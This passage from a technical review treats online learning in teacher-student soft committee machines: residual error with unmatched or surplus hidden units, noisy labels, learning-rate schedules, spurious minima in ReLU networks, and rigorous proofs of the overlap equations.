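When K is below M, each student unit specialises to a different teacher unit, which leaves M − K teacher units without a partner. Saad and Solla describe the final state with three overlaps. R and S keep their meaning for the teacher units that have a partner, and U is the overlap of every student unit with every teacher unit that has none. If the student vectors lie in the space of the teacher vectors, then

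Q = R² + (K − 1)S² + (M − K)U²

C = 2RS + (K − 2)S² + (M − K)U².

(The online text of Saad and Solla's conference paper shows an equals sign before the last term of C. It should be a plus sign, as Scarpetta and Saad have it in *On-Line Learning of Unrealizable Tasks*.)

The fixed point has no closed form. Saad and Solla approximated their numerical solution by

R = 1 − ((6√3 − 3)/8) · ((M − K)/K²) · (1 − 1/K)

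S = (1 − √3/6) · (M − K)/K³

U = (1/K) · (1 − 1/(2K²)).

Scarpetta and Saad later expanded the equations for large K and obtained nearly the same leading coefficients. They also showed a run with three student units and four teacher units at η = 0.2. The student units specialised to teacher units 1, 4 and 3, and all three kept a clear overlap with teacher unit 2. For these widths the approximation gives R = 0.93, S = 0.03 and U = 0.31.

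The overlaps U are small, but they lower the error. Each student vector tilts towards the unmatched teacher vector by about 1/K, and the K tilts together add roughly y_n/√π to the student's output. This is the best linear approximation to g(y_n), so the student misses only the nonlinear part, as it does on the plateau. For K = 3 and M = 4, the error formula with these overlaps gives 0.014. If the student reproduced three teacher units perfectly and ignored the fourth, its error would be 0.167. The error on the plateau, before any specialisation, is already 0.029, so specialising only halves it.

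To first order in 1/K, the residual error is

ε_g = ((M − K)/(6π)) { π − 3 + (2√3 − 3)/K }.

Each missing unit therefore adds about 0.0075 to the error of a wide student. That is 4.5 per cent of the error the unit would add if the student did not fit it at all, the same share as on the plateau. Scarpetta and Saad found that the residual error of wide students stays proportional to M − K even when M − K is comparable with K.

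The fixed output weights partly determine this end state, because they prevent a single student unit from replacing several teacher units. Şimşek and colleagues trained the output weights too. They proved that for erf units and perpendicular teacher vectors of length one, some stationary points have student units that each copy one teacher unit and others that each average a group of them. The best of these points has K − 1 copies and one unit that averages the remaining M − K + 1 teacher units. Its error equals the plateau error of a network with M − K + 1 units, which is 0.0116 for K = 3 and M = 4.

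Whether training finds this state depends on the ratio K/M. Şimşek and colleagues ran gradient flow from 20 random starting points for each pair of widths. When K was below about 0.46M, every run ended with K − 1 copies and one average. Above about 0.6M, every run ended with each student unit approximately copying a different teacher unit, much as in Saad and Solla's model. Both outcomes occurred between these thresholds. The approximate copies had the lower error only when K exceeded about 0.75M, so gradient flow consistently missed a better solution between 0.6M and 0.75M. These thresholds come from students with 8, 12 and 16 hidden units, and nobody has derived them. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that the state with one averaging unit is the best possible for small enough K/M.

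### Surplus hidden units

If two units of a soft committee machine copied the same teacher unit, the student would output that unit's contribution twice. Two shorter vectors do not solve the problem, because for large activations the sum of two erf units still approaches 2. Saad and Solla found that M student units specialise and that the vectors of the other K − M shrink to zero. (Two surplus units with exactly opposite vectors would also do no harm, since erf is an odd function.)

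Richert and colleagues obtained a different end state because they scaled the outputs to remove the mismatch between K and M. With four student units and two teacher units, each student unit contributes half as much to the output as a teacher unit, so two student units specialise to each teacher unit and none are left over.

A student with too many hidden units converges slowly. Suppose two student units share B_1, with vectors B_1 + d and B_1 − d. To first order in d, their deviations cancel in the output, so the linearised equations have no term that reduces d. Richert and colleagues found two eigenvalues of exactly zero for this case, one for opposite movements along B_1 and one for opposite movements along B_2. The other two eigenvalues, −0.011η and −0.111η, describe exponential decay.

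Only the curvature of the activation function makes d shrink. The curvature changes the output by an amount of order |d|², and therefore the error by order |d|⁴. The gradient is of order |d|³, so d falls as 1/√α and the error as 1/α², whereas the error decays exponentially when K = M. To reduce the error a hundredfold, the student needs ten times as many examples. Richert and colleagues confirmed the power law by integrating the equations to first order in η.

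### Noise on the labels

Now add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each label. Even a perfect student would then receive corrections, because its output would differ from the noisy label. For small η we can find the final error from a balance. Let D be the sum of the squared distances between the student vectors and the positions they would reach without noise. Near those positions, the linear terms in the equations of motion reduce D at the rate 4ηε_g. The noise increases it through the quadratic term, at the rate η²σ² Σ_i ⟨g′(x_i)²⟩. Setting the two equal gives

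ε_g = (ησ²/4) Σ_i ⟨g′(x_i)²⟩.

For a specialised unit the average squared slope is 2/(√3π) ≈ 0.37. A surplus unit with a vector near zero always operates at the steepest point of erf, where the squared slope is 2/π ≈ 0.64. With M specialised units and L = K − M surplus ones, the error is

ε_g = (σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3).

Goldt and colleagues derived this result by expanding the equations of motion around perfect learning. For L = 0 it agrees with the value √3ησ²K/(6π) that Saad and Solla found earlier for K = M. A surplus unit does not help the student learn the task, yet it adds √3 times as much error as a specialised unit because it responds more strongly to the noise. Goldt and colleagues describe a surplus unit as trying to specialise to a teacher unit whose weights are zero.

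The full expression, which also holds for larger η, agreed excellently with single training runs that used 784 inputs, η = 0.05 and σ = 0.01 and started from weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a teacher with two hidden units, the small-η formula predicts an error of 9 × 10⁻⁷ for K = 2 and 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ for K = 5.

Using a smaller learning rate for larger students weakens the effect but does not remove it. With η = 1/K, Goldt and colleagues found that the error still rises with K before levelling off at a value that does not depend on M. In the small-η formula this value is σ²/(2π), since nearly all the units of a very wide student are surplus. Averaging the gradient over several fresh examples lowered the error, but students with K = M still performed best. Linear networks show the same trend, so specialisation is not its cause. Their activation function has slope one everywhere,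 and their final error for small η is ησ²K/4.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, is a standard remedy for excess parameters. It did not help in any setting that Goldt and colleagues tried. Saad and Solla had reached the same conclusion, and suggested that weight decay works on a fixed training set by changing the error surface defined by that set. Online learning has no such surface. Weight decay also prolonged the plateau and, above a certain strength, made the symmetric fixed point stable, so that the student never specialised.

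Saad and Solla also studied noise on the activations of the teacher's hidden units. Some error then remains even as the learning rate goes to zero, because the student learns the average of the noisy labels. Since erf is curved, this average differs from the teacher's output without noise.

### Training both layers

If the student's output weights v_i differ from one, each unit's contribution to the noise formula acquires a factor v_i²:

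ε_g = (ησ²/4) Σ_i v_i² ⟨g′(x_i)²⟩.

Noise in the output weights hardly matters for large N, since there are only K of them. The formula favours students that divide a teacher unit among several hidden units. If n hidden units copy a teacher unit whose output weight is v*, and each has output weight v*/n, their squared weights add up to v*²/n.

Goldt and colleagues found that sigmoidal students reach such a state when they train both layers. In one experiment they used 500 inputs, two teacher units with output weights of 4, η = 0.05 and σ = 0.01. Of the five hidden units in the student, two specialised to one teacher unit and three to the other, and the output weights in each group added up to about 4. The student's output was thus a weighted average of several estimates of each teacher unit, in which the noise partly cancelled. The final error decreased with K. For a single teacher unit and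 small η, they obtained

ε_g = η(σv*)² / (2√3πK).

Larger students do not always reach the best division of their units among the teacher units, and some stayed for a long time on a plateau with an uneven one. If six student units share two teacher units, the sum of squared weights is v*²(1/5 + 1) = 1.2v*² for groups of five and one, and 0.67v*² for two groups of three. The difference in error is small in absolute terms, and so is the gradient that would even out the groups. ReLU students did not improve with width at all.

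Wider students can reach a lower final error even when the second layer is not trained. Richert and colleagues kept their scaled output weights fixed, with two teacher units, η = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, and the final error fell roughly as 1/K for K = 2, 4 and 6. However, their scaling also divides each unit's steps by K. If the learning rate is multiplied by K to compensate, the small-η formula gives a final error that does not depend on K. On this estimate, their wider students reach a lower error only because they learn more slowly.

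### Lowering the learning rate

With noisy labels or too few hidden units, the student continues to make errors on individual examples, so a fixed learning rate η leaves the final error above its minimum, by an amount proportional to η when η is small. Saad and Solla proposed keeping the learning rate constant until specialisation begins at some α_0, then lowering it as η_0/(α − α_0)^z. In numerical tests, z = 1/2 gave the fastest decay of the error in both cases. For noisy labels they used K = M = 3, η_0 = 0.7, σ² = 0.1 and α_0 = 4,000, and noted that they had no rigorous justification for the result.

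Leen and colleagues then solved the late stage of learning from noisy labels for K = M and reached a different conclusion. For z below one, the error falls as 1/α^z. With z = 1 it falls as 1/α, which is faster, but only if

η_0 > π/(4/√3 − 2) ≈ 10.2.

The threshold comes from the perpendicular components that add up to zero. Their squared lengths shrink at the rate 0.098η, which becomes 0.098η_0/α under this schedule, so they fall as α^(−0.098η_0). The error follows 1/α only if 0.098η_0 exceeds one. With Saad and Solla's η_0 = 0.7 it is only 0.07, which explains why z = 1 performed so poorly in their test.

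For students with too few units, Scarpetta and Saad showed that the error approaches its residual value as 1/α if η_0 exceeds 18π/(8√3 − 9) ≈ 11.6. This threshold is slightly higher because they also included the slow deviations within the teacher's space. It does not depend on M − K. The best η_0 for wide students is about 20.6. All these results describe the very end of training, which Leen and colleagues caution may take a student prohibitively long to reach.

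## Do ReLU units specialise in the same way?

A small ReLU student stalls on a symmetric plateau and then specialises, much as an erf student does. Wider students often fail to learn the teacher, even with as many hidden units as the teacher has. Some of their units end up pointing away from the teacher vectors they should match, and gradient descent can't correct their direction.

### A nonlinear part that ignores the sign

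ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero, has no upper limit, so doubling the length of J_i doubles what unit i contributes. It is also the sum of a linear function and an even one:

max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, has the same structure:

g(x) = 1/√(2π) + x/2 + (x² − 1)/(2√(2π)) − (x⁴ − 6x² + 3)/(24√(2π)) + …

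Apart from the linear term, ReLU's expansion contains only even-degree terms, whereas erf's contains only odd-degree ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the terms above degree two drive specialisation in wide networks, and for ReLU these terms start at degree four.

Since |x| is the same for x and −x, the nonlinear part of a hidden unit responds identically to B_n and −B_n. Only the linear part depends on the sign, and it adds up over the hidden units to half the activation of a single vector, the sum of all the J_i. The product of an even and an odd function averages to zero over Gaussian inputs, so the two parts contribute separately to the error. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, write it as

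ε_g = ε_even + ⅛ |Σ_i J_i − Σ_n B_n|²,

where ε_even is the error of the same networks with |x|/2 as their activation function.

Suppose every student vector matches its teacher vector except J_1, which equals −B_1. Then ε_even is zero, and the whole error of ½ comes from the difference between the sum of the student's vectors and the sum of the teacher's. The student can reduce this error by turning J_1 round, or by tilting its other vectors towards B_1 to make up the missing part of the sum.

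### The plateau with two hidden units

In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, Straat and Biehl (2019) derived the equations for the overlaps and solved them for K = M = 2 and η = 0.1, neglecting the η² term. The student reached a plateau where all four entries of R were about 0.52, then specialised. Simulations with 10,000 inputs agreed well. Linearising the equations at the plateau gave one positive eigenvalue, 0.24, for the same pure rotation as in erf networks.

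The ReLU plateau differs slightly from the erf plateau, though. At small η, the student vectors of an erf network coincide on the plateau. Solving the ReLU equations for a state with equal entries of R gives R = 0.52, Q = 0.72 and C = 0.38, which puts the two student vectors about 58 degrees apart. They have the same component along B_1 + B_2 and opposite components perpendicular to both teacher vectors.

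The sharp corner of ReLU explains the difference. A student with identical vectors has a corner in its output where the sum of the teacher activations is zero, but the average label bends smoothly as that sum changes. Opposite perpendicular components shift the corners of the two units to different inputs, which smooths the student's output on average. This lowers the error from 0.089 to 0.074.

The growth rate follows from the formula η⟨g″(x_i) g″(y_n)⟩, which also holds here. For ReLU, g″ is zero everywhere except for a spike at the corner, and the average becomes

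η / (2π√(Q − R²)) ≈ 0.24η,

in agreement with Straat and Biehl's eigenvalue. The time constant is 4.2/η, compared with 15.2/η for two erf units, so at the same small learning rate the ReLU student leaves its plateau more than three times as fast.

### The largest usable learning rate

For a network with a single hidden unit, Straat and Biehl kept the η² term and found that perfect learning is stable only for η below 2, compared with about 4.1 for erf. ReLU has slope 1 when the unit is active, so a step with η = 2 reverses the sign of the error on the example being learned without making the error smaller.

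For more hidden units, the η² term contains averages of four factors that have no known closed form for ReLU. In *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025) replaced these averages with a power series in the correlations between the activations, using the Hermite expansion up to degree ten. They used K = M = 2 and a graded teacher whose vectors had squared lengths of 1 and 2. At η = 1, the resulting curves closely matched the average of ten training runs with 1,000 inputs.

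As Citton and colleagues increased η, the plateau became shorter and higher, as it does for erf. Above η ≈ 1.22, the error rose for part of the training as the student saw more examples, which does not happen in the same system with erf units. The fixed point that causes the plateau disappeared at η ≈ 1.25. At η ≈ 1.26, the student's vectors began to grow without limit, and the error grew with them because ReLU is unbounded. An erf student's error stays finite even when its vectors diverge. They also found a separate unstable fixed point with identical student vectors, but their runs never reached it, which is consistent with the vectors being spread apart on the ReLU plateau.

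We can check the upper limit on the learning rate with the stability calculation used for erf, provided we keep the correlation between the perpendicular components of the two student vectors. Perfect learning then becomes unstable at η = 3 − √3 ≈ 1.27, the smaller root of η² − 6η + 6 = 0, whatever the lengths of the teacher vectors. Truncating the Hermite series may explain the small difference between the two limits. With two erf units, the limit is about 2.3, so the ReLU student loses some of its advantage in escape speed if each network trains close to its own limit.

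### Sharing a teacher unit

Straat and Biehl also trained three student units on two teacher units. With erf, the surplus unit's vector again shrank to zero. With ReLU, J_1 became B_1, while J_2 and J_3 each became half of B_2. Since g(ax) = a g(x) for positive a, the sum of the two half-length units reproduces the teacher unit exactly, as would any two positive multiples of B_2 whose coefficients add up to one. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that when the teacher vectors are perpendicular and have length one, a ReLU student reproduces the teacher exactly only if each student vector is a non-negative multiple of one teacher vector and the coefficients for each teacher vector add up to one.

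With two student units and three teacher units, student unit J_1 mainly specialised to teacher unit B_1, while J_2 had an overlap of 0.94 with both B_2 and B_3. A single erf unit could not replace two teacher units in this way, because its output never exceeds one. The length of a ReLU unit's weight vector acts as a positive output weight, so fixing the output weights restricts a ReLU student much less than an erf student.

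Goldt and colleagues observed the same sharing in their runs with noisy labels, for M = 2 and K = 5. At the end of training, each of the five ReLU units overlapped with at least one teacher unit. Despite this sharing, the ReLU student's final error in simulations grew in proportion to ησ²(K − M), the same scaling as for erf.

The earlier balance between learning and noise explains why. A ReLU unit has slope one on half of all inputs, however long its vector is, so the average squared slope is ½ for every unit and the small-η formula gives

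ε_g = ησ²K/8.

Every additional unit therefore adds the same amount of error, whether or not it helps to represent the teacher.

### Students that never finish

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) asked whether gradient descent always reaches a perfect student when K = M. They ran gradient descent directly on the generalisation error from 1,000 random starting points for each network size, with perpendicular teacher vectors of length one and as many inputs as teacher units. Up to five hidden units, every run seemed to succeed. With six, 0.3 per cent of the runs ended in a local minimum with an error well above zero. The share was 35 per cent with ten units, 80 per cent with fifteen and 94 per cent with twenty.

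A run that looks stuck could still be on a very long plateau, so Safran and Shamir proved that the minima exist. At each end point, they computed the gradient, the smallest curvature of the error, and a bound on how fast the curvature changes nearby, all with guaranteed precision. If the gradient is tiny and the error curves upwards strongly enough in every direction, a true minimum must lie very close by. They also proved that these minima remain when the network has more inputs, and that random teacher vectors in high dimensions almost always produce them. However, the percentages may not carry over to large N, because student vectors there start almost perpendicular to the teacher's.

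The minimum for six units has a simple structure:

| | Overlap with B_1 | Overlap with its own teacher vector | Overlap with each remaining teacher vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| J_1 | −0.60 | (B_1 is its own) | 0.22 |
| J_2 to J_6 | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 |

J_1 points about 40 degrees away from −B_1, and the other five student vectors tilt towards B_1, so the student vectors add up to almost exactly the sum of the teacher vectors. The linear part contributes only about 0.0005 to the error of 0.025. Nearly all the rest comes from the even part, which is the same for J_1 and −J_1, so small rotations of J_1 towards B_1 do not reduce the error.

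*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* connects these minima to online learning. At small learning rates they are attractive fixed points of the equations for the overlaps, so a student that comes close stays there, unlike on the symmetric plateau. They form families according to the number of student units that point against a teacher vector, and each family has its own error level. For a teacher with 17 units, the solutions from 10,000 random starting points ended as follows:

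| Units pointing the wrong way | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect student) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The remaining runs fall outside these five classes. In the same paper's comparison of training methods, only 77.5 per cent of runs succeeded for K = 19, so the exact figures call for some caution. In that comparison, about 13 per cent of runs succeeded for K = 17, whether or not the output weights were also trained.

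### Why extra units help, and when they don't

Safran and Shamir had already found that one extra unit reduced the failure rate, from 93 to 49 per cent for 19 teacher units. With two extra units, they found no bad minima in students of up to twenty units. Safran and colleagues later identified a mechanism. One unit of a trapped student can be split into two shorter units that point in the same direction and add up to the original. The output is unchanged, but the two units can now move apart. Under a condition on the lengths of the student vectors, which they checked numerically, moving the units apart can reduce the error, so the minimum becomes a saddle.

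This does not exclude new minima that exist only in the wider network. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied them using the symmetry that a trapped student retains. In the six-unit minimum, exchanging any two of the teacher vectors B_2 to B_6 together with their student units leaves the overlaps unchanged, so five distinct numbers determine all 36 of them. Minima with this structure form a family with one member for each network size. Arjevani and Field treated the size as a continuous variable, expanded the weights in fractional powers of it, and calculated the curvature of the error along the whole family.

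For K = M, the family with one exceptional unit consists of true minima when there are six or more units. With one extra student unit, such minima still occur for teachers with at least eight units. With two extra units, they all become saddles. These thresholds match the smallest cases in which Safran and Shamir found minima. Another family, which keeps the full symmetry of the perfect student, becomes weakly unstable with a single extra unit. For large networks, its negative curvature is about −0.0075, while most other curvatures are of order one or grow with the network.

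In the table, no run with K = 18 ended with exactly one unit pointing the wrong way, which seems to contradict this. The discrepancy may come from counting reversed student units rather than exceptional teacher vectors. In Safran and Shamir's minimum for eight teacher units and nine student units, two student units point against the same teacher vector, so the state would count as having two reversed units despite having only one exceptional teacher vector.

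Extra units do not always help. Zimmermann and colleagues built a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units, whose vectors point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees, and proved that bad minima exist for every student with three or more units. This does not conflict with the earlier results, because these teacher vectors are not perpendicular.

They also found a remedy that follows from the split into linear and even parts, which is to give the student a trainable linear connection directly from input to output. This connection can correct any error in the sum of the student vectors, so the hidden units only have to reduce ε_even, and a reversed unit does this as well as a correct one. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that no bad minima with non-negative output weights then remain once the student is at least as wide as the teacher, provided that the teacher's vectors all lie in a plane and its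 output weights are positive. They conjecture that the result holds without the restriction to a plane, which would extend it to the perpendicular teachers of Safran and Shamir.

Neither half of ReLU therefore seems to trap the student by itself. The trap arises because the same vectors have to fit both halves, and a student can fit the linear half while some of its units still point the wrong way. Leaky ReLU, which gives negative activations a small slope instead of setting them to zero, combines the same two parts in different proportions. According to *Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025), much less is known about how the minima change as this slope varies. The choice of activation function also matters when the student learns from a fixed training set, where *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*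 (2026) reports that ReLU units specialise through a continuous transition.

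## Have the equations been proved, and under what assumptions?

Since 2019, several groups have proved that a student with a fixed number of hidden units and a smooth activation function follows the equations for the overlaps ever more closely as N grows. Their theorems hold up to any training time α that stays fixed as N goes to infinity. They cover specialisation if the initial differences between hidden units do not depend on N, but not if the student starts from random weights, because it then leaves the plateau only after a time that grows with ln N.

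### The missing step

The average effect of a single example needed little further proof. With Gaussian inputs, the activations are exactly Gaussian for any N, so the formula for the average change in R is exact. In the η² term of the equation for Q, replacing |ξ|² with N causes a relative error of order 1/N.

The open question was whether the random parts of the changes cancel over a whole run. A simple estimate puts their sum at order 1/√N by treating them as separate contributions, but a random deviation in R also changes the average corrections that follow. Those corrections can enlarge the deviation, as they do on the symmetric plateau, so a proof has to bound the noise together with its amplification.

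Reents and Urbanczik wrote in 1998 that simulations usually showed self-averaging well but that a rigorous proof was still lacking. Their own proof requires a single limit on the average size of the changes that holds for every state the student could reach. Physicists continued to rely on self-averaging. Straat and colleagues, for example, list it as a separate step in the derivation, after averaging over the latest example and before passing to continuous time.

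### The first theorem for two-layer networks

Goldt and colleagues stated the first of these theorems in 2019, for a student that may also train its output weights and may receive noisy labels. They made four assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and so is the noise on the labels, up to a constant factor.
- The activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded.
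- The starting overlaps and output weights are fixed numbers, bounded as N grows.
- K, M, the learning rates and the noise strength are finite.

Let m^μ stand for all the overlaps and output weights after μ examples, and m(α) for the solution of the differential equations with the same starting values. For any time T, there is then a constant C(T), independent of N, such that

E ‖m^μ − m(μ/N)‖ ≤ C(T)/√N for every μ up to NT.

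E denotes the average over training runs. Increasing the number of inputs a hundredfold reduces the bound on the typical deviation tenfold. The bound applies to each point in training separately, so it does not by itself limit the largest deviation during a run.

The assumptions allow erf and tanh but exclude ReLU, which is unbounded and has a corner. Training normally starts from random weights, and the third assumption allows this. One first draws the weights, calculates their overlaps, and starts the differential equations from those values.

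### Average change plus accumulated noise

The proof splits each step into an average part and a random part:

m^(μ+1) = m^μ + f(m^μ)/N + ε_μ,

where f is the right-hand side of the differential equations and ε_μ is the random part, apart from a small error in the average. Whatever happened before, ε_μ has mean zero. Mathematicians call a running sum of such terms a martingale. The terms need not be independent, but they are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Each variance is at most a constant divided by N². After NT steps the total is at most a constant times T/N, and the accumulated noise is of order √(T/N).

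Two smaller errors remain. The first is in the average change at each step. Goldt and colleagues bound it by a constant times N^(−3/2), which adds up to order 1/√N over all the steps. For Gaussian inputs this error is smaller than the bound, as the estimate for |ξ|² shows, so the noise alone determines the rate. The second error comes from replacing the separate steps with a smooth curve, and it is of order 1/N.

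The proof controls the amplification by assuming that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the values of f at any two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. A gap between the run and the solution can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + L/N per step, and at most e^(LT) over NT steps.

The factor e^(LT) makes the theorem useless as a numerical guarantee. For K = 3 and η = 0.1, a perpendicular component shared by all the student vectors decays near the symmetric fixed point at a rate of about 0.32, and the Lipschitz constant L must be at least that large. A student with a thousand inputs leaves the plateau at α ≈ 450, by which time e^(LT) is at least 10⁶³. Over the same period, the deviations that grow near the fixed point do so by a factor of only about 8. The bound is so loose because L measures only how fast f varies, not whether deviations grow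 or decay. The theorem establishes that the limit exists, but the evidence that a network with 784 inputs is already close to it comes from simulations.

### Repairing the proof, and the difficulty with ReLU

Veiga and colleagues wrote that their 2022 proof fixes "a number of holes" in the earlier one. The main repair concerns the lengths of the student vectors. The changes in the overlaps have the form δ_i y_n or δ_i x_k. Goldt and colleagues argued that these changes are bounded because g and its derivatives are, but the activations y_n and x_k can be arbitrarily large. The typical size of x_k also increases with the length of J_k, so the proof must show that the student vectors do not become very long during the run. Veiga and colleagues do this by bounding all the moments of Q_ii.

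Their theorem applies to a student that trains only the first layer. It allows other learning rates and numbers of hidden units than the classical setting, which is what they needed for their phase diagram. If one training step advances time by δt, then

E ‖Ω^ν − Ω(νδt)‖ ≤ e^(Cτ) · log(p) · √δt

for all steps ν up to time τ. Here Ω^ν is the matrix of all overlaps after ν steps, Ω(νδt) is the solution of the differential equations, and p is the number of student units. The norm is the largest deviation of any single overlap. In the classical setting δt is 1/N, so the rate is again 1/√N. (For p = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the formula cannot hold literally in that case.) The weak dependence on p is an advance, since according to Veiga and colleagues the earlier method gave far too coarse a bound for wide students.

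The theorem requires both the activation function and the right-hand side of the differential equations to be Lipschitz continuous. ReLU meets the first condition but not the second. The reason lies in the η² term, which contains the product of the slopes of two student units. A ReLU unit has slope one when it is active and zero otherwise, so the average of this product involves the probability that both units are active:

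1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

where ρ is the correlation between their activations. As ρ approaches one, the slope of the arcsine becomes infinite. This happens when two student vectors become parallel, which is how surplus ReLU units share a teacher unit at the end of training.

Without Lipschitz continuity, the differential equations may not have a unique solution. For example, dx/dt = √x with x(0) = 0 has the solutions x = 0 and x = t²/4, and an arbitrarily small disturbance can determine which one the system follows. Nobody has observed this in ReLU students, but the proof does not rule it out. Veiga and colleagues showed that the equations are Lipschitz continuous as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix stays above some positive value. But this eigenvalue approaches zero when a student vector approaches its teacher vector, so they call the condition unrealistic during specialisation.

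### Why gradient flow needs a correction

*High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) places the equations in a more general theory of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using the gradient for one random example at a time. Its theorem applies to any finite set of quantities that summarise the weights, such as overlaps or the error, if their average changes depend only on the quantities themselves when N is large. It also requires regularity conditions, but only while the quantities stay within a bounded region. This more general theorem gives no rate of convergence.

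Let u be one of the summary quantities, δ the step size and G the gradient for the latest example. Expanding the effect of one step gives

u → u − δ G · ∇u + ½ δ² G · (∇²u) G,

where ∇u contains the first derivatives of u with respect to the weights and ∇²u the second derivatives. The linear terms follow gradient flow on the average error. For the overlaps, the quadratic terms produce the η² term in the equation for Q, which matters when δ is of order 1/N and vanishes for much smaller steps. Ben Arous and colleagues call the step size at which the correction first matters critical, and credit the teacher-student literature with discovering the effect.

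The correction can move the fixed points as well as the path towards them. Ben Arous and colleagues show this in a simpler task, where a vector x of n numbers is trained to match a fixed unit vector v. Each example is an n × n matrix equal to λvvᵀ plus Gaussian noise, where λ is the strength of the signal. Under gradient flow, the component of x perpendicular to v would shrink to zero, but with δ = c/n its squared length approaches c. The η² term gives the student vectors extra length on the plateau for the same reason.

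### Noise near a fixed point

At a fixed point the average changes vanish, so the noise is no longer negligible by comparison. To study it, one magnifies the deviations from the fixed point by √N. In the matrix example, let m̃ be √n times the overlap between x and v. From a random start, m̃ is of order one, and once the length of x has settled it obeys

dm̃ = 4(λ − 1) m̃ dt + 2√2 dB,

where dB is the increment of a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. For λ below one, the average change pulls m̃ back to zero. For λ above one, it drives m̃ away from zero, and x begins to align with v or −v.

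Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a version of this result for Gaussian inputs that applies directly to student networks with smooth activation functions. Near any fixed point of the overlap equations, the magnified deviations follow a linear equation with noise of constant strength.

We can work this out for the symmetric fixed point with K = M = 2. The number that decides which student unit takes which teacher unit is d = ¼(R_11 − R_12 − R_21 + R_22). One example changes it by (η/4N)(δ_1 − δ_2)(y_1 − y_2). If κ is the growth rate of d, which is η/τ at small η, then D = √N d obeys

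dD = κD dα + s dB, with s² = (η²/16) ⟨(δ_1 − δ_2)² (y_1 − y_2)²⟩.

The noise disappears if the student vectors are identical, because δ_1 and δ_2 are then equal on every example. When the vectors differ slightly, s² is proportional to Q − C. Fresh examples can therefore help break the symmetry only to the extent that the student vectors already differ, though they may differ only in directions perpendicular to the teacher's. Ben Arous and colleagues warn that a process can stay at an unstable fixed point for arbitrarily long if the noise vanishes there.

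### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The theorems of Goldt, Veiga and their colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, whereas Saad and Solla's derivation uses only the central limit theorem. Gheissari and Jagannath closed most of this gap for inputs with independent components. They proved that the differential equations are the same for every distribution with the same mean and variance, provided that the distribution has enough finite moments and the weights are spread over many components. For erf networks with K = M, 44 finite moments are enough, though they did not try to minimise this number. Inputs of ±1 satisfy this requirement. ReLU is again excluded because the proof requires the activation function to have three derivatives, but a smoothed ReLU is allowed.

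"Spread out" means that no component of a weight vector exceeds N^(−1/2+ζ), for some ζ below 1/8. With 10,000 inputs and ζ = 0.1, a vector of length one may have components up to 0.025, compared with a typical size of 0.01. Random weights satisfy the condition with high probability. The teacher vectors must satisfy it, but the student vectors need to do so only at the start of training.

The main step in the proof is showing that the student vectors stay spread across many components during training. Gheissari and Jagannath bound the growth of the largest component over any training time α fixed in advance. A central limit theorem with explicit error bounds then guarantees that the average changes stay close to their Gaussian values during that time.

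The condition on the starting weights is necessary. Gheissari and Jagannath give a counterexample from phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector when the labels do not reveal the sign of its activation. A short calculation shows how the equations can fail in such a task. Take a single student unit and a single teacher unit, both with g(x) = x², and let Q = 1 and R = 0. The linear part of dQ/dα is

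4η (⟨x²y²⟩ − ⟨x⁴⟩).

For Gaussian inputs this equals −8η, because ⟨x⁴⟩ = 3. If the inputs are instead ±1, the student vector is (1, 0, …, 0) and the teacher vector is spread out, then x² is always 1 and the linear part is zero. The overlaps are the same in the limit, but the student vector changes at a different rate.

Even with spread-out weights, the fluctuations near a fixed point can depend on the input distribution. If that distribution is skewed, the central limit theorem has a correction of order 1/√N, which disappears from the differential equations as N grows. At a fixed point, however, the other average changes are zero, and magnifying the deviations by √N turns the correction into an additional force of order one. Gheissari and Jagannath prove this for a single-unit student whose activation function is the sum of a quadratic and a cubic Hermite polynomial, with a teacher vector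 whose components are all equal. They expect the same in most other models.

The standard erf student may well be an exception. Its changes δ_i y_n and δ_i x_k stay the same if all the activations reverse sign, because erf is odd and its slope is even. The correction from skewed inputs involves an average that reverses sign when the activations do, and such an average is zero for Gaussian activations. By this argument, which is not in their paper, the first correction for erf units is only of order 1/N, too small to influence the escape from the plateau in the same way. The argument fails with biases, or with an activation function such as ReLU that has both odd and even parts.

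### The hidden manifold model

The pixels of an image are strongly correlated. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) introduced the hidden manifold model to represent such correlations in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*. They cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 14 dimensions, and that CIFAR10 images, which are small colour photographs described by 3,072 numbers, vary along about 35.

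In the model, each input starts as D independent Gaussian numbers, called its latent coordinates. A fixed matrix combines them into N numbers u_r, each with variance one, and a nonlinear function f turns each u_r into the input component f(u_r). The teacher computes the label from the latent coordinates, but the student receives only the input components.

The inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent, yet Goldt, Mézard and colleagues showed that the activations of student and teacher are still jointly Gaussian when N and D go to infinity in a fixed ratio. They call this the Gaussian Equivalence Property. The function f affects the activations only through three averages over a standard normal variable u:

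a = ⟨f(u)⟩, b = ⟨u f(u)⟩ and c = ⟨f(u)²⟩.

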